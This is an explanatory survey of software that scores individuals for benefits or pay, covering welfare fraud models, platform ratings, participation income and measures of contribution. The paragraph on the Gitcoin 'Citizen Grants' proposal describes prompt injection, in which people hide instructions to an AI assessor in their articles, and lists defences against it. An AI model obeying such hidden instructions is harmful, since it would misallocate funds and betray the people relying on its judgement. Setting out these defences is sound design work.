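# AI systems that judge individual contribution to allocate income or benefits

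## What these systems decide and how they work

Governments and companies use software to judge individuals in ways that can affect their income or benefits. The software may be a short list of rules, a statistical model, or a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, like those behind chatbots). Its output may determine whether a person receives a benefit, how much work a courier gets, or only whose file an official opens first. These systems fall into three groups.

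Welfare systems check whether people qualify for benefits, or select claims for review. In Britain, new claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance on their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* explains that a model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent, and staff review the riskiest requests before any money is paid. Platform systems score workers. The delivery company DoorDash combines six measures of a courier's record, including the share of offers accepted and customers' ratings, into one number that sets the courier's tier. Higher tiers get priority for the best-paid orders, according to DoorDash's *Overall Dasher Rating*. Proposed contribution systems would pay people for what they add to society. For example, a public fund might pay a man who looks after his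 neighbour's children, with an AI estimating from his records what the care was worth.

### Need, entitlement, suspicion and contribution

These systems may judge a person's need, legal entitlement, likelihood of fraud or contribution to others, and the same person can be judged differently on each. A disabled woman who applies for help at home may need eight hours a day but legally qualify for five. A mistyped address in her file may set off a fraud alert. She may also keep an eye on every elderly resident of her street, which the other three judgements would not take into account.

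Arkansas used an algorithm to judge need when it set the hours of home care that people received under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued the state over the algorithm, says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that thousands of residents lost hours, and that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. Systems can also judge need without deciding anyone's benefits. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes a tool that scans about 25,000 letters a day for signs of domestic abuse, suicide risk and similar problems, and gives staff a list of people who may need urgent help.

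Legal entitlement is narrower because it depends on whether a person meets conditions set by law. Marie Noon, whose case opens KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, met those conditions, but Michigan's benefits system denied her coverage. She paid hundreds of dollars for the medicines she takes for a rare disease.

Suspicion is a judgment about how likely it is that something in a claim file is wrong, not about the claimant's merits. A wrong payment is not necessarily fraud. American food-aid statistics count both overpayments and underpayments as errors, and most of the errors are unintentional.

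Contribution means what a person adds to a firm, a group or society, by some stated measure. Among the working systems above, DoorDash's rating comes closest to judging it, but it measures only a courier's usefulness to DoorDash, by the company's own criteria. Most of the evidence from welfare concerns entitlement or suspicion. That evidence is relevant to problems such as bad data, badly placed thresholds and ineffective appeals, but it is a poor guide to whether software can value a contribution. An auditor can check a benefit payment against the law but has no comparable text for checking a contribution.

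### From objective to appeal

These systems work in eight steps: objective, proxy, data, score, threshold, action, human review and appeal. People make a choice at each step and could have chosen differently. The early steps are easy to follow in SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food.

Congress has changed the objective of the systems used in SNAP. Starting in October 2027, a 2025 budget law will require most states whose payment error rate reaches 6% to pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of benefits, which the federal government used to cover in full. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, according to *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026), so state agencies now shop for software mainly to reduce payment errors.

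A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the actual objective. Here the payment error rate is the proxy for paying people correctly. It is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits, excluding any single error of $58 or less. It also excludes families that a state wrongly turns away. Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026) points out that states pay no penalty for improper denials, so a state could lower its rate while eligible households go without benefits.

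Analysts then choose which errors to predict. Better Government Lab's *QC Data Workshop* (2026) summarises a meeting of nearly 40 research and data staff from 15 states, most of whom predicted errors above the $58 tolerance. Some predicted errors of any size, and others looked at how large an error was and when it arose.

The training data come mainly from audits of randomly sampled cases, and there may be only about 1,000 of these a year. Analysts supplement them with indirect signs of missing information. For example, housing costs that look high relative to income help to predict errors because they may point to unrecorded earnings, though they may equally point to savings, debt or help from family.

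A score reduces all this to one number, and whoever sets the weights decides what the number rewards. DoorDash's *How Our Latest Pilot Aims to Make Our Rewards Program Even More* (2024) lists the weights from the first trial of its rating, which gave up to 35 points for completing orders, 30 for punctuality, 25 for accepting offers and 10 for customers' ratings. Silver status began at 60 points, gold at 65 and platinum at 75. A courier with no points from customers could still earn 90 and hold platinum. If the weights for customers' ratings and completed orders were swapped, the same courier could earn at most 65, which is gold. DoorDash has since increased the number of factors from four to six, and it reserves the right to change or end the programme at any time. Couriers can see their points, but the company alone decides what earns them. Researchers have had to work out Uber's pricing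 from drivers' own pay records.

The threshold is the score that triggers an action. The action is mild for Universal Credit advances, where the median legitimate request that the model flags is paid a day later than one that no fraud control has selected.

Human review of a system's output can come before or after the action. The department's staff are not shown the risk score or told that a model sent them the request, and some low-risk requests are mixed in so that reviewers do not assume every file is bad. One American state asks caseworkers to look at flagged cases but does not require it. Michigan's MiDAS, a system that the state set up in 2013 to police unemployment benefits, left human review until the very end. In States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), the law professor Michele Gilman says that claimants could get a person to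 review their case only by appealing to a judge, and that nobody could explain the system's findings once they got there.

A person refused a Universal Credit advance can appeal in the ordinary way or apply again, but there is no separate procedure for contesting the model's part in the refusal. The department withholds the model's architecture, its development data and the scale of its use under a freedom-of-information exemption.

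### Rules, trained models and language models

Three kinds of software can produce the flag or the score, and they go wrong in different ways.

A fixed rule applies criteria that a person wrote. The randomised trial *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors through Predictive Modeling* uses one as its point of comparison. Under that rule, reviewers take cases with benefits above $400 first, then those between $200 and $399, then the rest, with some discretion to pick out files that look questionable. Anyone can read such a rule and argue with it, but a bad rule harms everyone it is applied to. MiDAS treated any discrepancy in the data, however small, as fraud, and it created discrepancies itself by averaging a person's income instead of looking at individual pay cheques. Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, also relied on averaging.

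A trained model learns its rule from past cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) trains one on audited SNAP cases from 2022 and 2023. The training data include facts about each household, such as its size, income, housing costs and months since it was last approved, and whether its benefit differed from the correct amount by more than the tolerance. The method, gradient-boosted decision trees, builds a long series of small yes-or-no trees, each correcting the mistakes of the earlier ones. The model then estimates the probability of a payment error for every household in the 2024 data. Reviewers can use this probability to decide which cases to open first, but it doesn't show what is wrong with a case or whether anything is.

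Such a model can be no better than the case outcomes it learns from. For SNAP, these come from auditors who interview the household again and gather new evidence. The Universal Credit model learns from the outcomes of earlier advances. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment by the Department for Work and Pensions, counts a referral as correct when an official refused the payment, so even a mistaken refusal counts as correct. A risk model also helped choose which families officials would examine in the Dutch childcare benefits affair.

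In the design Chohlas-Wood describes, a language model would read the documents themselves, compare a pay slip with the wage the caseworker entered, check the sums against written policy and show a reviewer the exact mismatch. It cannot find what left no trace in the file, such as a job the applicant never mentioned. Michigan's error rate is nearly 10%, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), and the state already runs a tool that combines AI reading with fixed rules. Blake reports 17,500 reviews in three months and says officials have not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly.

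Language-model flags and risk scores miss different errors, so combining them looks attractive. Chohlas-Wood simulated the 26 states and the District of Columbia that started at or above the 6% limit. Flags alone brought 19 of the 27 below it, risk scores alone 25, and the two together 26. Where both risk scores alone and the combination succeeded, review using scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. Chohlas-Wood assumed, rather than measured, that the language model catches 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags are right. Depending on which kinds of error the model could see, flags alone brought between 14 and all 27 jurisdictions below the limit.

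Systems that read documents can go into use after limited testing. Before controlled live use, the British department tested its letter scanner on at least 15 invented documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with the personal details removed. Staff then checked its output by hand every day and adjusted the thresholds.

### One hundred thousand claims

Suppose an agency handles 100,000 claims, of which 3,000 contain an error. Its model flags 10,000 claims, and 1,200 of those contain an error. Checking 10,000 claims at random would find about 300 errors, so the model finds four times as many. But 8,800 of the people flagged (88%) are false positives, meaning their claims were correct. The model also misses 1,800 errors.

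Both descriptions are accurate. Errors make up 3% of all claims, and flagged claims are four times as likely to contain one, so 12% of flags are right. When errors are rare, even a good model flags mostly innocent people because there are so many more of them. The 8,800 correct claims flagged here are only 9% of the 97,000 correct claims.

The agency can move the threshold. These invented but realistic figures show what the same model might do at three settings.

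| Claims flagged | Errors caught | Errors missed | False positives | Flagged claims that were correct | Compared with random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 400 | 2,600 | 1,600 | 80% | 6.7 times better |
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 8,800 | 88% | 4 times better |
| 30,000 | 2,100 | 900 | 27,900 | 93% | 2.3 times better |

Raising the number of flags from 10,000 to 30,000 catches 900 more errors but puts 19,100 more people with correct claims under scrutiny, about 21 for each extra error caught. Cutting it from 10,000 to 2,000 spares 7,200 of these people but misses 800 more errors, or nine people spared for each error missed. Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of mistake at once; the agency needs a better model or better data for that. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how many people it is worth troubling to correct one payment, even if nobody at the agency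 has put it that way.

Staff time often determines which setting an agency chooses. State analysts reported that checking income alone takes roughly five minutes a file, and at that rate the three settings take about 170, 830 and 2,500 hours. Most of those analysts preferred a model whose flags are usually right to one that catches everything. The agency bears the staff hours and the federal penalty directly, but neither includes the time claimants spend waiting.

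"Times better than random" is also the figure that agencies like to publish, but on its own it leaves out most of what a claimant would want to know. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions says its advances model is 2.9 times better than random. At that ratio, 97% of flags would be wrong if 1% of requests were fraudulent, and 71% would be wrong if 10% were. The ratio also doesn't show scale. The department told a parliamentary committee that the model had led staff to reject around 7,000 requests in three years, directly saving less than £5 million. By comparison, the department paid out 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25 alone. It is now testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

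Performance can also drop between trial and live use. The pilot of an earlier tool for flagging Housing Benefit claims suggested that two in three flagged claimants were receiving the wrong amount. After three years of live use, the figure was one in three, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) by the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

The harm from a false positive depends on what happens to the person flagged. Michigan's auditor general reviewed 22,000 cases that MiDAS had marked as fraud and found no fraud in 93% of them, close to the 88% in the example. A British claimant wrongly flagged when applying for an advance typically waits one more day, whereas people in Michigan had ten days to answer an accusation of fraud, and the agency demanded roughly five times what it had paid them.

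## Proposals to pay people for judged contribution

The best-known proposal to pay people for contributing to society, Anthony Atkinson's participation income, dates from 1996 and does not involve AI. Atkinson, a British economist who studied poverty and inequality, proposed a basic payment for adults who took part in society in some recognised way, whatever they earned or owned and whoever they lived with.

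Atkinson (1996), in *The Case for a Participation Income*, disagreed with most other advocates of a basic income, who wanted it to replace social insurance, the system in which workers pay contributions and draw benefits when they are old, ill or out of work. He wanted to improve social insurance and use the new payment to reduce the number of people on means-tested benefits, which shrink as a claimant's other income rises. He also wanted to attach conditions to the payment. He thought an unconditional one would struggle to win political support because the Thatcher years had left a concern about welfare dependency in British politics, and there was similar concern in other countries.

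Under Atkinson's proposal, employees and the self-employed would qualify, as would people off work through illness or injury, people unable to work because of a disability, and unemployed people available for work. Students on approved courses, people caring for young, elderly or disabled dependants, and volunteers in approved organisations would also qualify. He called this "a wider definition of social contribution". A person either takes part or does not, so nobody has to decide whether a nurse contributes more than a volunteer.

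The Citizen's Income Trust, which favours an unconditional income, cites calculations by Malcolm Torry that Atkinson's criteria for a participation income would exclude only 1.2% of the British population, at considerable administrative cost. Atkinson accepted that his proposal would exclude some people who would have received an unconditional payment. Nearly two decades later, in *The 15 Proposals from Tony Atkinson's 'Inequality'*, he again recommended a national participation income, with a renewal of social insurance as the alternative.

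### The trilemma of participation income

The most thorough criticism concerns how officials would run the scheme. *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income* (De Wispelaere and Stirton, 2007) starts from three tasks that officials must carry out for any benefit: writing a rule for who qualifies, finding out who meets it, and paying those people.

To show how hard the rule is to write, they draft it three ways. The first requires at least ten hours a week of employment, self-employment, charity volunteering, university study or care for a parent, child or spouse. This is easy to understand, but it leaves out a woman who looks after her elderly neighbour, and it would encourage people to set up charities just to collect the payment. The second pays anyone "substantially engaged in an appropriate socially valued activity". This matches the purpose exactly but leaves claimants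 and officials unsure what counts. The third attaches a detailed table of approved jobs, courses, voluntary posts and care work. Whoever wrote it would have to foresee every useful thing a person might do, and the table would grow so long that caseworkers would take shortcuts.

Checking who qualifies is harder still, because payrolls show who has a job and universities know who has enrolled, but no register records who cares for whom at home. Officials could inspect people's homes, which is intrusive, or take their word for it, which invites cheating. Payment is difficult for a similar reason. A participation income has to reach people outside any institution and stop when they stop taking part, whereas a scheme limited to workers and students can rely on employers and colleges to confirm who qualifies, and a universal payment needs no such checks.

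De Wispelaere and Stirton conclude that the scheme can meet only two of a government's three aims: including everybody who contributes, in whatever way; using a real test to separate those people from the rest; and keeping its administration bearable for officials and the people they check.

A government that wants both breadth and a real test needs what the two authors call ironclad administration, with inspections, threats and sanctions that much of the population has to put up with. If it wants a real test at low cost, it will count only what existing records show, which is mostly jobs and formal study. This excludes carers and volunteers and turns the scheme into workfare, which requires people to work or train for their benefits. Claimants may even be worse off than under workfare, because the scheme lacks the training and childcare that workfare programmes at least promise. A government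 that wants breadth at low cost can accept people's own accounts, but then the condition is symbolic and the scheme is close to a universal payment.

Each choice drives away some of the scheme's supporters. Some want a basic income and accept Atkinson's condition only as a way to get it. Others, such as the political theorist Stuart White, believe that people who share in what a society produces owe something in return, and would not accept an unenforced condition. The philosopher Brian Barry guessed that the cost, intrusion and fraud would lead a government to drop either the scheme or the condition. De Wispelaere and Stirton point out that the government could just as easily tighten the condition.

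The evidence comes from existing welfare programmes, mostly American ones, because there was no full participation income to study. In one, most sanctions were for missed appointments or badly completed forms, and some families lost their whole grant as a result. This is good evidence that people are punished for poor paperwork under tests of conduct, but weaker evidence about how a government that wanted to include nearly everyone would behave.

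### Replies from 2018

*The Political Quarterly*, which had published Atkinson's article, ran a special issue on his participation income proposal in 2018. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international charity, lists the papers in *Political Quarterly special issue on Tony Atkinson’s Participation Income* (2018).

In *Participation Income and the Provision of Socially Valuable Activities*, Pérez‐Muñoz argues that a participation income could meet neglected social needs better than an unconditional one. People with an unconditional income may volunteer, but they choose where. If a town has nobody to visit its housebound residents, a conditional scheme can let people qualify for the income by making those visits. Pérez‐Muñoz treats the power to choose the approved activities as the scheme's main advantage, whereas De Wispelaere and Stirton had treated it as a burden. The scheme can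 meet neglected needs this way only if whoever chooses the activities knows which needs are unmet.

*The Case for a Participation Income* (Hiilamo and Komp, 2018) found elements of a participation income in the active labour market policies of Denmark, Finland, Germany and the Netherlands, which are meant to move unemployed people into work. Denmark took a narrow approach. Parts of a participation income can therefore be run in practice, but these examples are within employment policy, where the trilemma predicts that a cheap scheme with a real test will end up.

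The title of De Wispelaere and Stirton's paper calls the case against participation income "Political, Not Merely Administrative". If they are right, better administration would not rescue the scheme. The reciprocity argument still has supporters. The Social Policy Association's *Participation Income Outperforms Basic Income as a Future Social Security Model* warns that an unconditional income would become unstable if many recipients did as little paid or useful work as they could.

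### Amodei's suggestion that AI systems do the paying

Atkinson assumed an economy that still needed most people's work, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised the possibility of payment by AI systems while discussing a future in which that work might not be needed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he predicted that people would stay economically useful for some time, even after AI could do most tasks better, because some work would still be cheaper for people to do. In the long run, he expected AI to become so capable and cheap that this would no longer be true.

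He then listed some possible replacements for wages. One was a large universal basic income, though he suspected it would be only a small part of the answer. Another was a capitalist economy of AI systems that would hand out resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", using a judgement ultimately derived from human values. Perhaps the economy would run on "Whuffie points", or people might prove economically valuable after all.

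Amodei gave the idea one sentence in a long essay. He wrote that all these solutions had "tons of possible problems", that nobody could know whether they made sense without a lot of experimentation, and that people would have to prevent possible exploitative or dystopian outcomes. He did not say who would translate human values into a payment rule, or what a person could do about a low assessment.

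In Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003), Whuffie is a running score of how much other people respect someone, and it replaces money. The novel is set in a future without scarcity or permanent death, and the narrator's score collapses during the story. Whuffie depends on other people's opinions, whereas in Amodei's sentence AI systems do the judging. There are written proposals for both kinds of scheme.

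### Endorsements, AI scores and tokens

HumaneRank, an online proposal, belongs to the first kind. People would endorse one another every month, and a fund would divide money according to the endorsements, with a basic floor for everyone. An endorsement counts for more if it comes from a person whom others endorse heavily. This is the principle of PageRank, the method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages by the links between them. In the standard formula, the share of person *i* among *N* people is

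share(*i*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × the sum, over everyone else *j*, of [share(*j*) × the fraction of *j*'s endorsements that go to *i*]

where *d* is the part of the fund that follows endorsements and the rest is split equally.

In an invented example, a fund using such a rule has £4,000 a month for four people and splits a fifth of it equally, so everyone gets at least £200. Ana, Ben and Dev all endorse Cara, and Cara endorses Dev. Cara receives £1,889 and Dev £1,711, while Ana and Ben get only £200 each. Dev gets so much from a single endorsement because it comes from Cara, who receives the most. If Cara endorses Ana the next month instead, Dev falls to £200 and Ana rises to £1,711, though neither has done anything different. The rule also rewards collusion, since Ana and Ben would each have received £1,000 if they had endorsed only each other from the start.

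Designers can limit that kind of collusion by deciding in advance whose trust matters. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *eigenkarma trust at scale*, describes a tool for forums and grant-makers that scores people by how much a chosen seed group trusts them, directly or through others. For instance, a grant-maker could see which applicants rank highest when the seed group is made up of researchers who study the inner workings of AI models. A different seed group could produce quite a different ranking. The post recommends using the scores to save time on technical assessment, but not as a replacement for due diligence.

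*Citizen Grants GCP*, a proposal on the forum of the open-source funding platform Gitcoin, would have an AI estimate what people's work is worth and distribute funds accordingly. Against people who hide instructions to the AI in their articles (prompt injection), it suggests a prompt that looks for such instructions, a ban of perhaps a year for offenders, randomly reworded prompts, and a manual check of the 100 highest earners. For people who flood the web with praise of themselves, it proposes a lower score rather than a ban, because an enemy could plant the praise to get someone banned. The proposal does not explain how an AI would tell planted praise from real praise, and under its rule an enemy could still lower a rival's income.

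Some schemes pay only the contributors to a single organisation. This makes judging easier than it would be across a whole society, because colleagues have a fair idea of who did what and revenue shows roughly how much there is to share. In *PEP-16*, JackALaing proposed that Pocket Network, a blockchain project, give its contributors 20% of its future revenue in monthly payments. At the time, they could be paid only by applying for grants after doing the work, which was risky for them. The shares would at first be set using Coordinape, a tool that lets colleagues allot tokens to one another.

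Tokens could also reward individual tasks. A person would do a task from an approved list, a checker would confirm it, and the person would receive tokens that expired if unspent. Expiry would stop people from hoarding tokens or living indefinitely on old work, but it would also stop them from saving for an illness, when they could not earn more. The checker would confirm only that the task was done, so the task's value would depend on the judgment of whoever wrote the list.

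### Does cheap assessment solve the trilemma?

AI weakens one part of the argument against participation income. De Wispelaere and Stirton objected to the vague rule about "socially valued activity" because caseworkers would each apply it differently. Amodei, in a passage about courts, calls AI the first technology that can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way". A model given the rule, a claimant's account and any supporting records could apply the same interpretation to everyone at little cost. It could also work through a table of approved activities too long for any caseworker.

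Judging contribution also burdens claimants. A model needs evidence, and most care at home leaves none, so either people record their days hour by hour or the system collects evidence from their phones, messages and bank accounts. Adam Smith, quoted by De Wispelaere and Stirton, called the burden that officials impose on citizens "trouble, vexation, and oppression". AI makes it cheaper for a government to impose this burden, so the government has less reason to limit the number of checks.

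Errors would matter too because, as with benefit fraud, few claimants would be ineligible. If 100,000 people claim, Torry's figure implies that 1,200 of them do not take part in society by Atkinson's criteria. An assessor that wrongly refuses 2% of the others turns away 1,976 people who qualify. Even if it also catches all 1,200 who don't, 62% of its refusals are wrong. Enforcement lax enough to pay every claimant would cost the fund 1,200 undue payments but would refuse nobody who qualifies.

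Lower assessment costs would do even less to resolve the disagreement over what counts as a contribution. De Wispelaere and Stirton doubt that a modern plural society could agree on which activities are socially valued. People would disagree about whether to pay for raising children, preaching, campaigning against a new road or making video games. When human caseworkers assess contribution, this disagreement leads to inconsistent decisions. A single AI model would decide consistently, but only because its developers or the responsible ministry had chosen what counts for everyone, taking that power from thousands of local offices. Citizens could help write the criteria, which would make the choice more legitimate but no less contested. Measuring how much each person contributes, as Amodei's suggestion and the Gitcoin proposal would require, is harder than applying Atkinson's yes-or-no test.

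According to BIEN's summary of a later article, De Wispelaere and Stirton also warn advocates of unconditional basic income against assuming that technology will make it unproblematic to administer.

### What AI company leaders proposed in 2026

By 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies were mostly discussing payments that required no judgement of contribution. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a significant part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support. He suggested a universal basic income, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax, and mentioned universal capital accounts as another option. Before that point, he preferred measures to slow job losses, such as wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. His economic proposals no longer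 included AI systems that decide what to reward. He also wrote that policy could not directly address people's need for meaning and purpose, which society would have to work out. This is a reason not to make the payment depend on whether a person's activities are judged worthwhile.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also lists sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing as options for a period of unprecedented unemployment, though the company says it is less certain about the right answers for that scenario.

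Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had long supported a universal basic income. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that he now prefers "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed sum of money. In April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labour, and a four-day week. In a May interview described in Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026), Altman said that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough and that citizens should own a stake in the wealth AI creates. Income from such a stake would rise and fall with AI's returns, and a citizen's share would not depend on conduct.

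Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, makes the most far-reaching proposal. He wants the American government to send out cheques for a "universal high income" and argues that robots will produce so much that the money will not cause inflation. He expects work to become optional in less than 20 years, and perhaps in 10 or 15. He made a similar prediction earlier at the VivaTech conference. According to the transcript in Language Log's *The future of AI*, he said that in a benign scenario probably nobody would have a job and there would be no shortage of goods or services. The payments he proposes depend on that abundance.

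De Wispelaere and Stirton note that even with universal payments, a government has to decide which residents are entitled, how much they get and how often, and whether everyone gets the same amount. It can make these decisions without finding out how each person spends their time.

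## Can one person's contribution be measured?

A scheme that pays people in proportion to their contribution needs a numerical measure of each person's contribution. Economists usually start from marginal product, the extra output from adding one more worker, or one more hour of work, while everything else stays the same. If a bakery makes 400 loaves a day with four bakers and 460 with five, the fifth baker's marginal product is 60 loaves. Textbook theory predicts that in a competitive market the baker's wage will equal the value of those 60 loaves, since a bakery that offered less would lose its bakers to rivals and one that offered more would lose money.

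If a bakery has five equally good bakers, any of them could count as the fifth. Marginal product therefore measures the value of having one more baker, which is what an employer needs to know when hiring. It doesn't show which loaves each baker made, and when people depend on one another's work, it can't be used to divide their output among them.

### One output, several shares

Suppose A, B and C work together and produce 180. Alone, A would produce 60, B 30 and C nothing, perhaps because C only maintains machines. A and B together would produce 120, A and C 90, and B and C 30.

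C's contribution is 0 if an assessor counts what C can produce alone, and 60 if the assessor counts what C adds to the other two, whose output rises from 120 to 180 when C joins. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a compromise, now called the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds on arrival over every order in which the three could have joined.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
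|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 150 | 30 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 150 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 100 | 55 | 25 |

For a team of *n* people, the general formula is

share(*i*) = the sum, over every group *S* that leaves out *i*, of [*s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [output of *S* with *i* − output of *S*]

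where *s* is the number of people in *S* and the first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly that group arrives before *i*.

The Shapley value is the only formula that always pays out exactly the total, gives equal shares to people who add the same amount to every group, gives nothing to someone who never adds anything, and gives each person the same amount whether an assessor takes two projects separately or together. But a scheme's designers may not care about all four properties. The nucleolus, another established formula, lacks the last one. It compares what each person or group receives with what they could produce by themselves, and makes the smallest of those margins as large as possible.

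| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | 60 | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| Shapley value | 100 | 55 | 25 | 180 |
| Nucleolus | 90 | 60 | 30 | 180 |
| Equal shares | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| Last to join | 150 | 90 | 60 | 300 |

Paying each person the amount the team's output rises when they join last would take 300, but the team has only 180. Paying each person what they would produce alone distributes 90 and leaves unassigned the other 90, which exists only because the three work together. The remaining rules all distribute exactly 180 but divide it differently. Depending on the rule, C can receive anything from 0 to 60 for the same work.

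In a real team, the assessor would also have less information than in this example, because they would see only the total of 180. The other six figures would be guesses about groups that never worked on their own, and a team of 20 has more than a million possible groups. An error about one group can reduce the share of someone outside it. If the assessor puts the output of A and C at 120 instead of 90, B's Shapley value falls by 10 and those of A and C rise by 5 each. To contest this, B would have to show what A and C would have produced without B.

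A person's measured contribution also depends on who else is available. Suppose D can do exactly the same job as C, and the team needs only one of them. Output stays at 180, but C's Shapley share falls from 25 to 7.5, and the amount C adds by joining last falls from 60 to zero.

### What people do once money depends on the measure

This section has so far treated everyone's effort as fixed, but a payment rule changes how people work. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the Finnish economist Bengt Holmström showed that if only a team's joint output can be observed, no way of dividing all of it will get everyone to work as hard as would be best for the team. For example, one of three people with equal shares might be able to work an extra hour that adds £30 to the output. If she would need at least £20 to make the hour worth her effort, her £10 share is too little and she won't work it, though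 the team as a whole would have been £10 better off. Each of the three would need to keep the full £30 from such an hour to weigh the decision correctly, but the same £30 can't go to all of them.

Holmström's solution is an outsider who pays the team in full if its output reaches the best level and keeps the money if it doesn't. Any member who slacks then loses a whole share. But members also lose their shares if a colleague's illness lowers output, and the outsider gains whenever the team fails.

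This result assumes that nobody can tell who did what, so software that records each person's work weakens it. But jobs with several parts raise another problem, which Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), using examples that included a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. If the parts of a job compete for a worker's time, a stronger reward for the part an employer can measure draws effort away from the part it can't. In eight hours, a carer who earns £5 for each logged visit makes £80 from half-hour visits and £40 from hour-long ones, so she has a reason to keep visits short and skip conversation. Where the unmeasured part matters enough, a flat wage can be the best arrangement, even if the employer can measure the other part perfectly. The argument weakens if the two parts go together, for instance if a carer can't log a visit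 without spending time with the person.

A language model could read the carer's notes and score how attentive she was, which would make more of the job measurable but give her a reason to write more attentive notes. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical relationships tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In a benefit system, a proxy may follow the objective closely until people start aiming at the proxy. Customers' ratings on platforms have a similar problem, as they tend to creep upwards until nearly everyone has top marks.

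A score for contribution can mislead even when nobody cheats. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes several ways a proxy can fail, the simplest being that a high score reflects luck as well as merit. If luck accounts for half of the variation in a score, people who score 20 points above average are typically only about 10 points above average in what the score is supposed to measure.

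Designers can respond by changing the proxy often, checking a random sample by hand, or keeping the formula secret. Secrecy is probably the easiest, but then people cannot work out why they received what they did or argue that it was wrong.

### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

An assessor for a whole society would also need to know a great deal about what is useful, and where. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central body could know this. His opponents, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, thought a planning board with enough information could direct an entire economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied that much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is going back half empty or which shop has spare stock when supplies are interrupted. The people on the spot have this knowledge,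 but it would be out of date by the time a board had collected it.

Amodei cites a counterargument from economist Erik Brynjolfsson that large companies such as Walmart and Uber may now hold enough information centrally to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. Amodei is more doubtful. He suspects that an economy is like a chaotic system, whose complexity people have to manage mostly from the bottom up, and he does not think governments should hand economic policy to an AI even if it could do the job.

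Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, turn the counterargument into a model in which a head office and two local managers divide their earnings by the Shapley value. They use the formula to describe the result of bargaining, without claiming that anyone deserves their share. Each manager has knowledge that makes the local equipment useful. As long as that knowledge can't be passed on, the three do best if each manager also owns the local equipment. A café manager who owns the ovens has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat, because she could still earn from that knowledge if she and the franchise stopped working together.

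AI can put local knowledge in a form that head office can copy. It digitises records, learns skills from transcripts and sensor data, and finds patterns that people would miss. This makes central ownership more attractive, especially where local decisions affect one another. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, central ownership is certain to produce more if coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort by more than 1 + 3*α*, where *α* is the fraction of that return the manager could get alone. If *α* is a third, that means more than doubling the return. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that centralisation can extend to political power and give people less reason to develop their own skills.

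The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) thinks this reply misses half of Hayek's point. He argues that Hayek cared as much about how people adapt to change and create new information as about how they use existing information, and that some of this knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". On this view, even an extremely capable language model would lack some of the knowledge it needed.

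The Walmart example is weaker evidence than it seems that a system could judge individual contribution, because a shop learns about its customers from sales, and every sale leaves a record with a price. An hour spent with a housebound neighbour leaves no record and has no price. The missing price is also a problem for Hayek's argument, which relied on market prices to bring scattered knowledge together.

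### When scoring individuals is worth its cost

Even a perfect score costs money that could have gone to recipients. Several economists and computer scientists have asked when the expense is justified. They study need, not contribution, so their results don't show whether a score of a person's usefulness would be right, but the same weighing of cost against benefit applies to such a score.

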